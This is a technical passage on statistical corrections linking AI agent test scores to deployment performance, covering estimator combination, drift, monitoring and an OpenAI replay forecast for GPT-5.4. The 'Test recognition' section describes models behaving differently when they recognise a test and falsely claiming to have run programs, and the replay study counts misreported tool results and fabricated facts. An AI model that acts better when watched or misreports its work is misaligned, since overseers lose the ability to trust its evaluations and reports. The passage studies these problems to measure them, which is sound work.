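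It follows from a classical result that no such combination can beat the unbiased estimate at every possible bias. What an evaluator can find out is where it helps and where it hurts. For the company's 60 deployment cases and 2,000 test cases, with approximately normal errors and known variances, the typical errors in percentage points are:

| True bias of the test result | Test result alone | Deployment cases alone | Combination |
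|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 6.3 | 6.6 |

The combination helps if the bias is below about 9 points. It does the most harm when the bias is around 17 points, which is large enough to distort the estimate but hard to detect with 60 cases. A much larger bias is obvious from the data, so the test result gets almost no weight. Oberst and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and proved that if the estimates are independent and their variances are known, the squared error never exceeds 2.25 times that of the unbiased estimate.

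With matched pairs, the company has a better option in the tuned correction described earlier, which has a standard error of about 5.2 points at any bias. This combination would have a smaller error only if the bias were below about 5 points. Combining makes more sense when the company has test results but cannot copy its deployment cases.

Another method in their comparison first tests whether the two estimates differ significantly, and pools them if they do not. In the example, the difference of 10 points is only 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant, so the method pools the estimates. The pooled estimate gives the test-environment result 97% of the weight and comes to 69.7%, almost 10 points too high. With 60 cases, the significance test would detect a true bias of 10 points only about a third of the time. Treating an insignificant difference as no difference is therefore a poor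 rule for small samples.

Oberst and colleagues recommend simulating a combination of data sources before using it. They based their simulation on a blood pressure trial with 9,361 patients and added 100,000 invented patient records in which people with kidney disease were more likely to get the intensive treatment. Combining the two sources reduced the error as long as kidney disease multiplied the odds of that treatment by less than about 2.7. They do not provide confidence intervals, and an ordinary interval around a combined estimate would be unreliable because it ignores the remaining bias.

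### Bayesian borrowing

Bayesian statisticians make the assumption about the bias explicit. With a power prior, the evaluator counts each test case as a fixed fraction of a real one. At 1.2% each, 2,000 test cases count as 24 real ones, which gives the 62.9% calculated above. The weakness of this method is that the fraction stays the same even when the test and real results disagree. If the agent succeeded on only 40% of the real cases, the same prior would still pull the estimate up to 48.6%.

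A robust mixture prior can respond to such a conflict. The company might assign a 50% probability to a small bias (standard deviation of 5 points) and 50% to a possibly large one (standard deviation of 30 points). If the success rate is 70% in the test and 60% in deployment, the probability of the small bias rises to 65%, and the combined estimate is 64%. If the deployment rate is 40% instead, that probability falls below 1% and the estimate is 41%, close to the deployment average.

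This approach is still subject to the limit that Oberst and colleagues describe. In the first case, the estimate is 4 points too high if the true rate is 60%, because the prior allowed a small bias and the data could not rule it out. However, readers can see the prior, dispute it, and recalculate the estimate with a different one. The prior should come from evidence about similar test environments, not from the scores it will be combined with.

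Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Data Integration for Policy Evaluation*, combine historical data with a new experiment and treat choosing the weight between them as a decision problem. They apply pessimistic learning algorithms, which score each option by a cautious estimate of its performance instead of the most likely one. An evaluator who took this approach would give the test result less weight when its bias is uncertain, and would gain less if the test environment turned out to be accurate.

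## Reusing a correction for a new system or a later period

Suppose the company replaces its agent with a new release. The new release succeeds on 80% of the test copies, compared with 70% for the old one. No customer has used the new release yet, so the only matched pairs are the 60 from the old one. The simplest forecast adds the old rectifier to the new test score, which gives 80 − 10 = 70%.

Writing 1 for the old release and 2 for the new one, the average error of this forecast is

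E[F₂] + E[Y₁ − F₁] − E[Y₂] = E[Y₁ − F₁] − E[Y₂ − F₂]

The simulator's errors cancel within one release, however large they are, but they cancel across releases only if the average difference between deployment and test scores stays the same. A forecast for the same agent in a later period depends on the same assumption, because the traffic or the test environment may have changed.

The company also has to decide which relation it expects to stay the same. Each of these choices reproduces the old release's 60% exactly:

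| What stays the same | Forecast for the new release |
|---|---|
| Difference between the success rates (−10 points) | 70% |
| Ratio of the success rates (60/70) | 69% |
| Ratio of the failure rates (40/30) | 73% |
| Deployment success after a test success (79%) and after a test failure (17%) | 66% |

The old pairs cannot show which forecast is right, and the forecasts differ more as the new test score moves away from the old one. At a test score of 95%, they would range from 75% to 93%.

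### Corrections that failed to transfer

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) show how to check this assumption. They use outputs from one system to learn a function that predicts a more trusted score from a cheap grader's score. For each new system or period, they collect a few trusted scores and test whether the function's average prediction error is zero. If the test fails, the evaluator either learns a new function or declines to report an absolute score.

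One study tested the reuse of a correction on five chat systems answering 4,961 prompts. The correction function learned on the base system also worked for a near-copy, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, overstating its scores by 0.31 on average. Because this failure was large and deliberately produced, it is weak evidence about the smaller changes between ordinary releases. The trusted scores also came from another language model, GPT-5, rather than from people or real use.

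Reusing a correction can also increase error after an ordinary release. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) studied 20 pairs of successive configurations of one coding agent on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. Language-model graders judged the patches, and the benchmark's unit tests supplied the reference verdicts. With uncorrected grades, the estimated difference between two configurations was wrong by 3.8 points. Correcting the new configuration's grades with error rates measured on the old one raised the error to 19.5 points.

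Reusing an old correction can make a comparison between releases less accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose the company's grader had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 on the old release, which succeeded on 60% of requests. The new release succeeds on 65%, but its failures look more convincing, so specificity falls to 0.70. The grader passes 65% of the old outputs and 72.25% of the new ones, which overstates the 5-point improvement by 2.25 points. Applying the old error rates to the new pass rate gives 69.7%, and the overstatement grows to 4.7 points. The correction stops the grader's errors from shrinking differences between releases, but dividing by Youden's J, here 0.75, also magnifies the effect of the changed error rates and any sampling noise in the old ones. That noise probably explains part of the increase to 19.5 points.

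More capable agents seem to produce more convincing failures. Jiapeng Li found that the graders accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents, even after accounting for the task. Eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, showed the same pattern on the same issues. If so, a correction estimated on an older agent would tend to overstate the performance of a more capable release. The evidence is observational and relies on the unit tests being correct, and independent human review of the patches is still pending.

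### A line through three releases

With several past releases, an evaluator can estimate the relation between test and deployment instead of assuming one. Williams and colleagues did this as a baseline for their replay forecasts. Their test was Challenging Prompts, a set of production prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. For each category of disallowed content, they fitted

log(deployment rate) = a · log(test failure rate) + b

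to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then entered GPT-5.4's test failure rate to forecast its deployment rate. If a is 1, doubling the test failure rate doubles the deployment rate. If a is 0, the test carries no information about changes in deployment. Each category had its own a and b, estimated from three points. In the table, deployment rates are per 100,000 responses.

| | Sexual content: test failures | Deployment rate | Non-violent wrongdoing: test failures | Deployment rate |
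|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 | 11.4% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 | 16.3% | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 | 7.7% | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast | 6.7% | 53.9 | 0.0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4, actual | | 110.2 | | 11.4 |

For sexual content, the published rates give a slope of about −0.96, which predicts that a model that fails the test more often will misbehave less in deployment. The three points lie very close to this line, with a correlation of −0.99. But a line has two parameters, so three points leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter around it. A 95% interval therefore extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction, instead of the usual 1.96. The interval for the slope runs from about −3 to 1, which includes both no relation and a proportional one. The interval for GPT-5.4's deployment rate runs from about 20 to 150. Even these intervals assume that the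 scatter is random and follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale.

The slope is also negative for violent wrongdoing. A developer might reject such slopes as implausible, but should do so using a rule chosen before seeing the outcome. Partial pooling, which shares information about the slope across categories, would give more stable lines, but it would still assume that the next release follows the pattern of the last three.

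A correction estimated on one model may not hold for a later one. Prompts that made old models misbehave are a selected sample, and a developer may train later models on similar cases. Test failures could then fall sharply while behaviour on ordinary requests hardly changes. Reusing a correction also requires the scoring to stay the same. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's test failure rates because the graders had changed since that model's release.

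### When the test finds no failures

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the fit needs an adjustment when a model never fails the test. Williams and colleagues used Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K failures in N trials with

(K + ½)/(N + 1)

For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4's observed failure rate of zero was replaced with a small positive rate. The forecast of 0.7 implies that this rate was roughly 0.16%, far below the rates of 7.7% to 16.3% used to fit the line. The substituted rate also depends on the number of prompts, so with ten times as many prompts and still no failures, the forecast would have been about 0.1.

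For extremism, all three earlier models had zero test failures. If each faced the same number of prompts, their smoothed test rates are identical, so the three points lie on a vertical line and every slope fits equally well. If the numbers of prompts differed, the smoothed rates would differ too, but the fitted slope would reflect only how many prompts each model faced.

GPT-5.4 also had no extremism failures in the test. If every system had been tested on the same number of prompts, any of the possible lines would have forecast the geometric mean of the earlier deployment rates, roughly 0.5 per 100,000. The published forecast was 0.1 per 100,000, so the numbers of prompts presumably differed. The actual rate was 4.6 per 100,000. Smoothing makes it possible to compute a forecast, but an evaluator whose test counts are all zero should report that the test provides no basis for one.

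### Drift in deployment traffic

A correction can go out of date even without a new release, because a single model's misbehaviour rates change from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation was larger within a deployment than between adjacent deployments. Their comparison left out weeks with few data and all of GPT-5.4. Above the 75th percentile, variation between deployments was larger, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model. For instance, the rate at which models misstated tool results rose from 65 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4.

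The models' standing instructions changed, and users may also have asked for different things. Some of the variation must be chance, since several categories occurred fewer than ten times per 100,000 responses. The comparison therefore doesn't show how quickly user requests change, but it suggests that a correction's age matters as well as the release it came from.

### Recent or longer samples

Including older pairs makes a correction more precise, but those pairs may reflect conditions that no longer hold. Suppose the company scores 60 new pairs each month and wants to estimate the current rectifier. If the true rectifier drifts at a steady rate, averaging the last k months adds a bias equal to (k − 1)/2 months of drift. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, combining bias and sampling error.

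| Months pooled | No drift | Drift of 2 points a month | Drift of 5 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 12.7 |

The best window is three months when drift is slow and two when it is faster, but the company does not know the speed in advance. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) presents a rolling window whose length adapts to the data, without assuming a particular pattern of change. The approach also estimates the difference between two models' errors. No such method can respond to drift that sampling noise hides, so with 60 pairs a month, a change of a few points can persist for a long time before the window shortens.

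Longer samples are better when requests vary by season, because last month's requests may not represent next month's. Williams and colleagues chose a long window for this reason and for its broader coverage, but their later analysis suggested that the most recent traffic may have been better. They also warn that good forecasts across the GPT-5 series do not mean that forecasts will stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. If the company gives its agent access to email for the first time, no window of old requests will contain the email tasks that customers start sending.

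### Test recognition

The relation between test and deployment scores can also change between releases if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the old release falsely claims to have run a program in 10% of deployment cases. It recognises half of the company's test cases and never makes a false claim in those, so its test rate is 5%. The new release behaves the same way in deployment but recognises 90% of the test cases.

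| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in the test | 5% | 1% |
| Forecast from adding the old 5-point difference | 10% | 6% |
| Forecast from doubling the test rate | 10% | 2% |
| False claims in deployment | 10% | 10% |

The difference measured from the old pairs included the average effect of the old release recognising tests, so that release's corrected rate was right. The old pairs don't show how often the next release will recognise a test or what it will do when it does. The correction would also be wrong if the company made its test more realistic, because the model would recognise the test less often and the old difference would be too large.

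The detector used by Williams and colleagues classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional test runs as evaluations, and only 5.38% of production conversations. The misclassified conversations often came from users who were testing the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

These figures do not show that the model behaved differently in the tests. The detector was a separate run of GPT-5.2 that received the finished transcript and was asked directly where it came from. The model that produced the transcript was not asked this, and at each step saw only what had happened up to then. It may not have considered whether it was in a test, and a model that does consider this may still act as usual.

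The researchers also checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated. In alignment tests, which look for deceptive or other unwanted behaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of production conversations. They found no such reasoning in the capability tests, although the detector also recognised nearly all of those runs. Automated monitors judged that awareness influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. This is closer to evidence of changed behaviour, but it depends on how the monitors interpreted the reasoning. An experiment would be more convincing, such as running the same cases with and without the cues that reveal a test and comparing the scores.

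Rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production on all three of the study's measures of awareness. Realistic copies therefore reduce how much test recognition can change Y − F from one release to the next, but the company still has to measure this difference again for each release.

### What should trigger new pairs

A company has to notice a change before it can renew its correction. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, propose recording the model and provider, the settings, the versions of the tools and surrounding software, the data, and the program that checks the results. They also propose noting when the company cannot verify which model a provider is serving. They keep corrections to the checking program separate from improvements in the agent. They have not yet shown that this proposal, led by researchers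 at the consultancy PwC, improves results.

After any change that could affect Y or F, the company should draw new pairs at random from current traffic and use the same copying rule for the test-only cases. For a new release, it can first send a small random share of requests to the new agent, score 60 of them in both settings, and expand the release if the result is acceptable. Scoring a few pairs every week also helps catch changes that nobody recorded.

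A changed result on a single case proves little, because results also vary between runs of the same agent. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison of coding agents in which the median share of tasks that switched between pass and fail was 13% when researchers reran an unchanged agent. The median was also 13% when they replaced the software around the model. The company can get a baseline for this noise by running the unchanged agent twice.

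The grader needs a separate check. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) keeps a fixed set of outputs with human scores and regularly has the current grader rescore them. A change in the product cannot affect these old outputs, so a shift in their scores points to a change in the grader. In 60 runs where a new model version silently replaced the grader, the method always detected the change and never attributed it to the product. But as Jiapeng Li points out, fixed outputs cannot reveal errors the grader makes only on a new agent's work. The company therefore needs new pairs even when the grader's scores on the old outputs are stable.

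### Intervals valid under repeated looks

If the company checks its correction every month, it can't rely on an ordinary 95% interval, because 12 independent checks have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of raising at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Overlapping checks on accumulating data aren't independent, so this formula doesn't apply to them, but they also raise the chance of a false alarm. Yitao Li simulated the common practice of running a significance test on a rolling window after every new observation, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing changed.

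*Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the alternative, a confidence sequence. An ordinary interval contains the true value with 95% probability at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The company can therefore check the result after every pair and stop whenever it likes. Some versions provide this guarantee only approximately and need larger samples.

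The betting method used for the robot trials can provide such a sequence for Y − F. To test whether the rectifier is still −10 points, a gambler starts with 1 unit of capital and bets that the rectifier has fallen below that value. A case that succeeds in the test and fails in deployment multiplies the capital by 1.45, a case that fails in the test and succeeds in deployment multiplies it by 0.45, and a case with the same result in both multiplies it by 0.95. If the average difference is still −0.10, the bet is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40, however often the company checks.

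If the rectifier has fallen to −30 points and 4% of cases succeed only in deployment, the capital typically passes 40 after about 60 pairs. If the rectifier has fallen only to −15, passing 40 takes about 600 pairs even with the best stake. Monitoring can therefore catch a serious failure of the old correction fairly quickly, but a few months without an alarm do not show that the correction is accurate to within 5 points.

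The −10 is itself an estimate, which an alarm rule should take into account. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitor a failure rate instead of the rectifier. They compute an upper limit U₀ for the rate under the original conditions and, at each step t, a lower limit Lₜ for the average rate since monitoring began. The monitor raises an alarm if

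Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where ε is the deterioration that the evaluator will tolerate. Each step combines a few true scores with many predicted ones by prediction-powered inference, and the coefficient on the predictions may depend only on earlier steps. The probability of ever raising a false alarm then stays below a chosen limit, however bad the predictions are.

Averaging over the whole period delays detection of a change. If the agent's failure rate is 40% for a year and a new release raises it to 60%, the average takes four more months to reach 45%. If the company tolerates a rise of 5 points, even perfect data would not justify an alarm before then. The company should restart the average at each release.

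It should also monitor important conditions separately. In experiments by Yitao Li, a single monitor for all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but separate monitors detected it using the same number of trusted scores. Each separate monitor needs stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays the same.

The company may want to review doubtful cases more often than others. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, give confidence sequences that stay valid when the decision to check a case depends on its proxy score and all earlier results. They weight the difference found in each checked case by the inverse of its probability of being checked, as is done for oversampled cases. In an earlier version of the paper, the bound used to set the interval's width grows as the smallest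 checking probability shrinks, so a very low routine checking rate makes the interval wide. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows more generally how to add predicted scores to sequential methods, including ones that detect when a change occurred, without losing their guarantees.

### Widening or dropping the old correction

Before the company has collected any pairs for the new release, it can still use the old rectifier with a wider interval. Suppose the rectifier has typically changed by about 5 points between past releases. The old value of −10 has a standard error of 5.6 points, so its standard error as a forecast for the new release is √(5.6² + 5²), or about 7.5 points. With only a few past releases, the 5-point figure is partly a judgement, and the company should report it along with the forecast.

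Suppose 60 new pairs then give a rectifier of −18, also with a standard error of 5.6. The 8-point difference from the old value is smaller than the 9.4 points that would be typical if the assumption about past changes is right. Weighting the two values by their precision gives −15, with a standard error of 4.5 points. If the new pairs give −40 instead, the 30-point difference is more than three times the typical one. The weighted average would be −29, far from the −40 that the new pairs support, so the company should drop the old correction and use the new pairs alone.

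The company should set the limit for dropping the old value before it sees the new scores. A significance test is as poor a guide here as it was for pooling test and deployment results. With 60 pairs from each release, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the rectifier only if the change were about 22 points or more. If the company needs an interval with guaranteed coverage, it should use only the new pairs, even when the old ones seem to agree.

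## Checking the accuracy of a correction

The company's tuned estimate is 59%, with an interval from 49% to 70%. A reader deciding whether to rely on it has four questions. Is the estimate close to the true success rate? Do intervals computed this way contain the true value as often as they should? Would the method rank several agents correctly? Is the estimate more accurate than one based on the 60 deployment scores alone?

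Doing well on one of these checks is only weak evidence that a correction will do well on the others. An interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true value but is too wide to be useful. A test environment that overstates every agent's success rate by 30 points still ranks the agents correctly. A corrected estimate can also be close to the truth only because the deployment scores were already close, even if the test results added nothing.

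### Held-out deployment cases

The obvious check is to keep some deployment cases out of the correction and compare their average with the estimate. With 20 held-out cases and a true success rate of 60%, that average has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/20) = 0.11, or 11 points. If the estimate were 10 points too high, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the error only about 15% of the time. A detection rate (or power) of 80% would take

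n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.10² ≈ 188

held-out cases, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. If the held-out cases are matched pairs, the company can compare their average Y − F with the rectifier instead, which lowers the number to about 149. But a company that could score another 188 cases would hardly need the correction. Together with the first 60, they would give a plain average with a standard error of 3.1 points.

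Holding cases out also makes the correction less precise. With 20 of the 60 pairs set aside, the standard error of the tuned estimate rises from 5.2 points to 6.3, the same as the standard error from using the 60 deployment scores alone. The company can recompute the estimate from all 60 pairs after the check, but it will have learned very little from the check.

One wrong estimate also doesn't show that the method is biased. An unbiased method with a standard error of 5.2 points will miss by 10 points or more about one time in 20. Even if the company later learned the exact success rate, it would have only about an even chance of detecting a 10-point bias from a single estimate.

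### Comparison with deployment data alone

To check whether the correction helped, the company can compare both the corrected estimate and the plain deployment average with a later, larger sample. Sampling noise in the later sample adds the same amount to both expected squared errors, so it does not favour either method. But one comparison is weak evidence, because with standard errors of 5.2 points for the corrected estimate and 6.3 for the plain average, the corrected estimate would be closer to the truth only about 61% of the time. Showing that it is closer more than half the time would take well over 100 repetitions of the whole study.

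The robot grasping study by Xu and colleagues included only one such comparison, in which the corrected estimate was much closer to the result of a larger sample. A correction that improved accuracy only slightly would often produce such a result by chance. If their assumptions hold, the standard error formulas are a better guide to how much a correction would improve accuracy on the company's own data.

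### Random folds and whole releases

Cross-validation makes better use of a small sample than a single held-out set. The company randomly divides its 60 pairs into, say, five groups of 12, computes the correction from four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. For a plain rectifier, the average error over the five groups is always exactly zero, because whenever one group's average is above the overall average, the other groups together are below it by a matching amount. The company therefore cannot use cross-validation to detect bias in the rectifier. It can use it to choose between corrections, such as one rectifier for all tasks or separate ones for routine and hard tasks, by comparing how well they predict individual cases.

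Splitting the scored cases into random groups tests only whether a correction works for more cases like them. If a customer's requests resemble each other, putting some in the training data and others in the test data will make the correction look more accurate than it would be for a new customer. The company should therefore keep each customer's requests in the same group. If it wants to use the correction for a new programming language or release, it should leave one whole language or release at a time out of the training data and test on it.

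Suppose that three invented releases had rectifiers of −4, −10 and −19 points, each estimated from 60 pairs. Random cross-validation over all 180 pairs would again give an average error of zero. Predicting each release from the average of the other two gives errors of 10.5, 1.5 and 12 points, with a root mean square of 9.2. This is a more realistic measure of how the correction would do on a fourth release, but sampling noise alone would produce about 6.9. Predicting the first release from the later ones also uses information the company would not have had at the time. Using only earlier releases leaves two predictions to check, with errors of 6 and 12 points, and scoring more pairs from the same three releases would not add to that number of predictions.

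### One simulator in place of reality

Coverage is harder to check because a single interval either contains the true value or does not. To measure a coverage rate near 95% with a standard error of one percentage point, an evaluator needs about 475 independent repetitions and a true value to compare them with. Three misses among 20 independent 95% intervals published by a developer would be weak evidence of a problem, because at least three would miss about 8% of the time even if the intervals were correct.

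Repeatedly drawing subsets from one bank of real trials is a poor check because it overstates an interval's coverage. Suppose an evaluator has 120 trials, draws 60 of them at a time, and counts how often the interval contains the average of all 120. Each draw contains half of the bank, so its average varies less around the bank's average than a fresh sample's average would vary around the true mean. An ordinary interval that appeared to have 95% coverage in this test could have a true coverage of only 83%.

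A sim-to-sim test avoids the shortage of real trials by using one simulator in place of reality and another as the test environment. Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim this way, using two lighting settings of one simulator. They ran the general-purpose robot policy under both settings and drew 100 pairs, plus up to 2,000 further runs from the "test" version. They then used 400 held-out environments in the "real" version to compute the mean that the intervals should contain. They also tested the control-variate interval of Luo and colleagues, which relies on Chebyshev's inequality.

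At the 90% level, every method that used simulation gave narrower intervals than the real trials alone. At higher confidence levels, only the SureSim intervals kept this advantage. The coverage of the control-variate intervals appeared to get worse as the number of simulations grew, but coverage was measured against an imprecise reference mean. With a score variance of 0.116, the mean of 400 environments has a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with about 1.1 for a corrected estimate from 100 pairs and 2,000 extra runs. Even valid intervals will miss an imprecise reference more often as they narrow. The researchers acknowledge that a rigorous test needs artificial data.

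The SureSim and control-variate intervals were also tested on numbers drawn from a distribution with a known mean of 0.5, using 100 pairs and up to 10,000 proxy scores. All the SureSim intervals had the required coverage in every setting. The control-variate intervals had too little coverage at the lower confidence levels when there were many proxy scores. Wherever they were narrower than SureSim's, they also missed the true mean too often, except in one setting at 99% confidence. Each result comes from 100 repetitions, so a measured coverage near 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

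Badithela and colleagues attribute the failure to an overly optimistic estimate of the control variate's variance, but that may not fully explain it. A 90% Chebyshev interval extends 3.2 estimated standard errors in each direction, while an interval based on a bell curve extends only 1.6. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, coverage below 90% means the true standard error was almost twice the estimate. A variance estimate from 100 pairs is rarely that far off, so the implementation or the way the data were generated may also have contributed. The result is a good reason to test such intervals before using them, but it does not show how often they would fail elsewhere.

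The sim-to-sim test was also easier than the experiments with real trials. Its paired scores had a correlation of 0.97, compared with about 0.7 at best in the real experiments. The variance of Y − F was 5% of the variance of Y, whereas in every real experiment it was more than half. Changing the lights does not reproduce a simulator's errors in contact physics and object shape. The test-only runs also matched the simulated half of the pairs, with average scores of 0.732 and 0.731. In the real experiment with four starting positions, where the extra objects came from another source, those averages differed by about 5 points. The test therefore satisfied the assumption that the real experiment was most likely to violate.

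A sim-to-sim test can include such violations on purpose. The company could treat a sandbox with unreliable tools as deployment and one where every tool works as the test environment. It could then make the copies worse until the correlation fell to about 0.6, or draw the test-only cases by a different rule, and record when coverage began to drop. This would show which violations the method tolerates, but not how large the violations are in real deployment.

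### Whether the test ranks systems correctly

A developer choosing between several systems may care more about their order than about their exact success rates. Researchers usually check the order with two measures. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of system i and Sᵢ its success rate in the test environment, with averages R̄ and S̄. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

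and equals 1 when the test results lie exactly on a rising straight line against the real ones. This is the same formula as for the correlation between Y and F, but here each point is a whole system and not a single case. A high correlation across systems does not mean that matched pairs for one system will be highly correlated, so it does not predict how much a correction will gain.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures errors in a test's ranking of systems. For each pair of systems that the test puts in the wrong order, the violation is the gap between their real success rates, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. The MMRV is the average of each system's largest violation, so 0 is the best value. Suppose three agents have real success rates of 60%, 55% and 30%, and the test swaps the top two. Their largest violations are 5, 5 and 0 points, and the MMRV is 0.033. If the real rates were 60%, 35% and 30%,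 the same swap would give an MMRV of 0.167. Spearman's rank correlation would be 0.5 in both cases because it uses only the ranks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* uses both measures for this reason.

Neither Pearson correlation nor MMRV detects bias, as another invented example shows:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the test | 80% | 85% | 90% |
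| Success in deployment | 40% | 50% | 60% |

The Pearson correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, yet the test overstates success by 35 points on average and halves the differences between agents. Subtracting 35 points from every score would give 45%, 50% and 55%, which still understates the improvement from A to C. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, a 2025 study of simulated surgical robots, measures the average overstatement with a third measure, the mean bias error, which is the average of Sᵢ − Rᵢ.

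*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* introduced MMRV in 2024 along with SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot environments. SIMPLER's stated aim was to preserve the order of policies, not to reproduce their real success rates. For six policies on three groups of tasks, the best version of the simulator had an average Pearson correlation of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. Three of the six were snapshots of one policy at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and after convergence. Policies that differ this much are easier to rank than fully trained competing policies, and a wide range of success rates also tends to raise the Pearson correlation.

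In the same study, MMRV depended little on bias. When the researchers varied the background and textures for three policies, five of the seven settings had the same MMRV, 0.087, even though their average gap between real and simulated success ranged from 20 to 33 points.

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, built simulated scenes automatically from a single video and compared three to five policies on each of seven tasks, with 25 runs per task. The average Pearson correlation was 0.911 and the average MMRV 0.018. The published success rates also give the mean bias for each task, in percentage points:

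| Task | Policies | Mean bias | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 3 | −47 | 0.883 | 0.000 |
| Store marker | 3 | −39 | 0.915 | 0.000 |
| Throw away trash | 3 | −21 | 0.910 | 0.067 |
| Cup in bowl | 5 | −15 | 0.907 | 0.016 |
| Marker in cup | 5 | −2 | 0.995 | 0.008 |
| Serve fruits | 5 | +5 | 0.960 | 0.016 |
| Clear table | 5 | +8 | 0.810 | 0.016 |

On the task of storing a marker in a drawer, the three policies succeeded 48%, 60% and 32% of the time in reality but 4%, 20% and 0% in simulation. The simulation ranked the policies correctly, but its success rates were too low to use as forecasts. Clearing a table has the lowest correlation between simulation and reality but one of the smaller biases. The bias ranges from −47 to +8 points across tasks, so a rectifier estimated on one task would make the results for another less accurate.

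The high correlations are also less certain than they look. If simulated and real performance were unrelated and each followed a bell curve, a sample of only three policies would still show a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in seven. The policies' real-world ranking is uncertain too, because with 25 runs each, the 12-point difference between the policies that succeeded 60% and 48% of the time has a standard error of 14 points.

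Ranawaka and colleagues raised the average correlation on the first three tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 by starting the simulated runs with some steps already done, such as opening the drawer. The mean bias for the marker task changed from −39 to +8 points. But they compared these shortened simulated tasks with the complete real ones, so the easier start may simply have offset the simulator's tendency to understate success. The shortened tasks are still useful for finding which step a policy fails on.

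Pooling several tasks into one correlation can hide ranking errors. Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, and policy B succeeds 80% and 10% of the time. If the simulator swaps their scores on both tasks, it ranks the worse policy higher on both, yet the correlation over the four points is 0.96, mostly because the easy task is easy in both settings. *H2RBench* (2026), which tests how well robots learn from human demonstrations, computes its Pearson and Spearman correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. It also reports MMRV within tasks, which would reveal such a reversal.

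### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4

The replay study by Williams and colleagues is an unusually thorough check because they recorded forecasts for 20 categories of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. Eleven categories concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing facts or misreporting tool results, and the model saying that it is being evaluated. They registered point forecasts without intervals, so the study tests accuracy but not interval coverage.

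The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay environment more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, almost four weeks after the measurement window had closed. This amendment changed the forecasts but not the categories, hypotheses, scoring rule or statistical tests, and nobody on the team inspected the outcomes until 21 April. These precautions protect against adjusting forecasts to fit the results, but the final forecasts were not made before release.

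After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the figures used for comparison. The forecasts from Challenging Prompts, the set of difficult prompts, contained an error, and fixing it made that baseline stronger. GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts had been miscopied as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7. The table gives the p-values at each stage. A p-value here is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the replay forecasts as the one observed, if they were no better than the baseline.

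| Stage | Against the previous release's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The replay forecasts were therefore not demonstrably better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They had lower loss than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but Williams and colleagues do not call that result confirmatory because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

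### Direction and size of the changes

The replay forecasts did best at predicting the direction of change. Over three successive releases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases that also had Challenging Prompts results for comparison. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, of which replay got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective.

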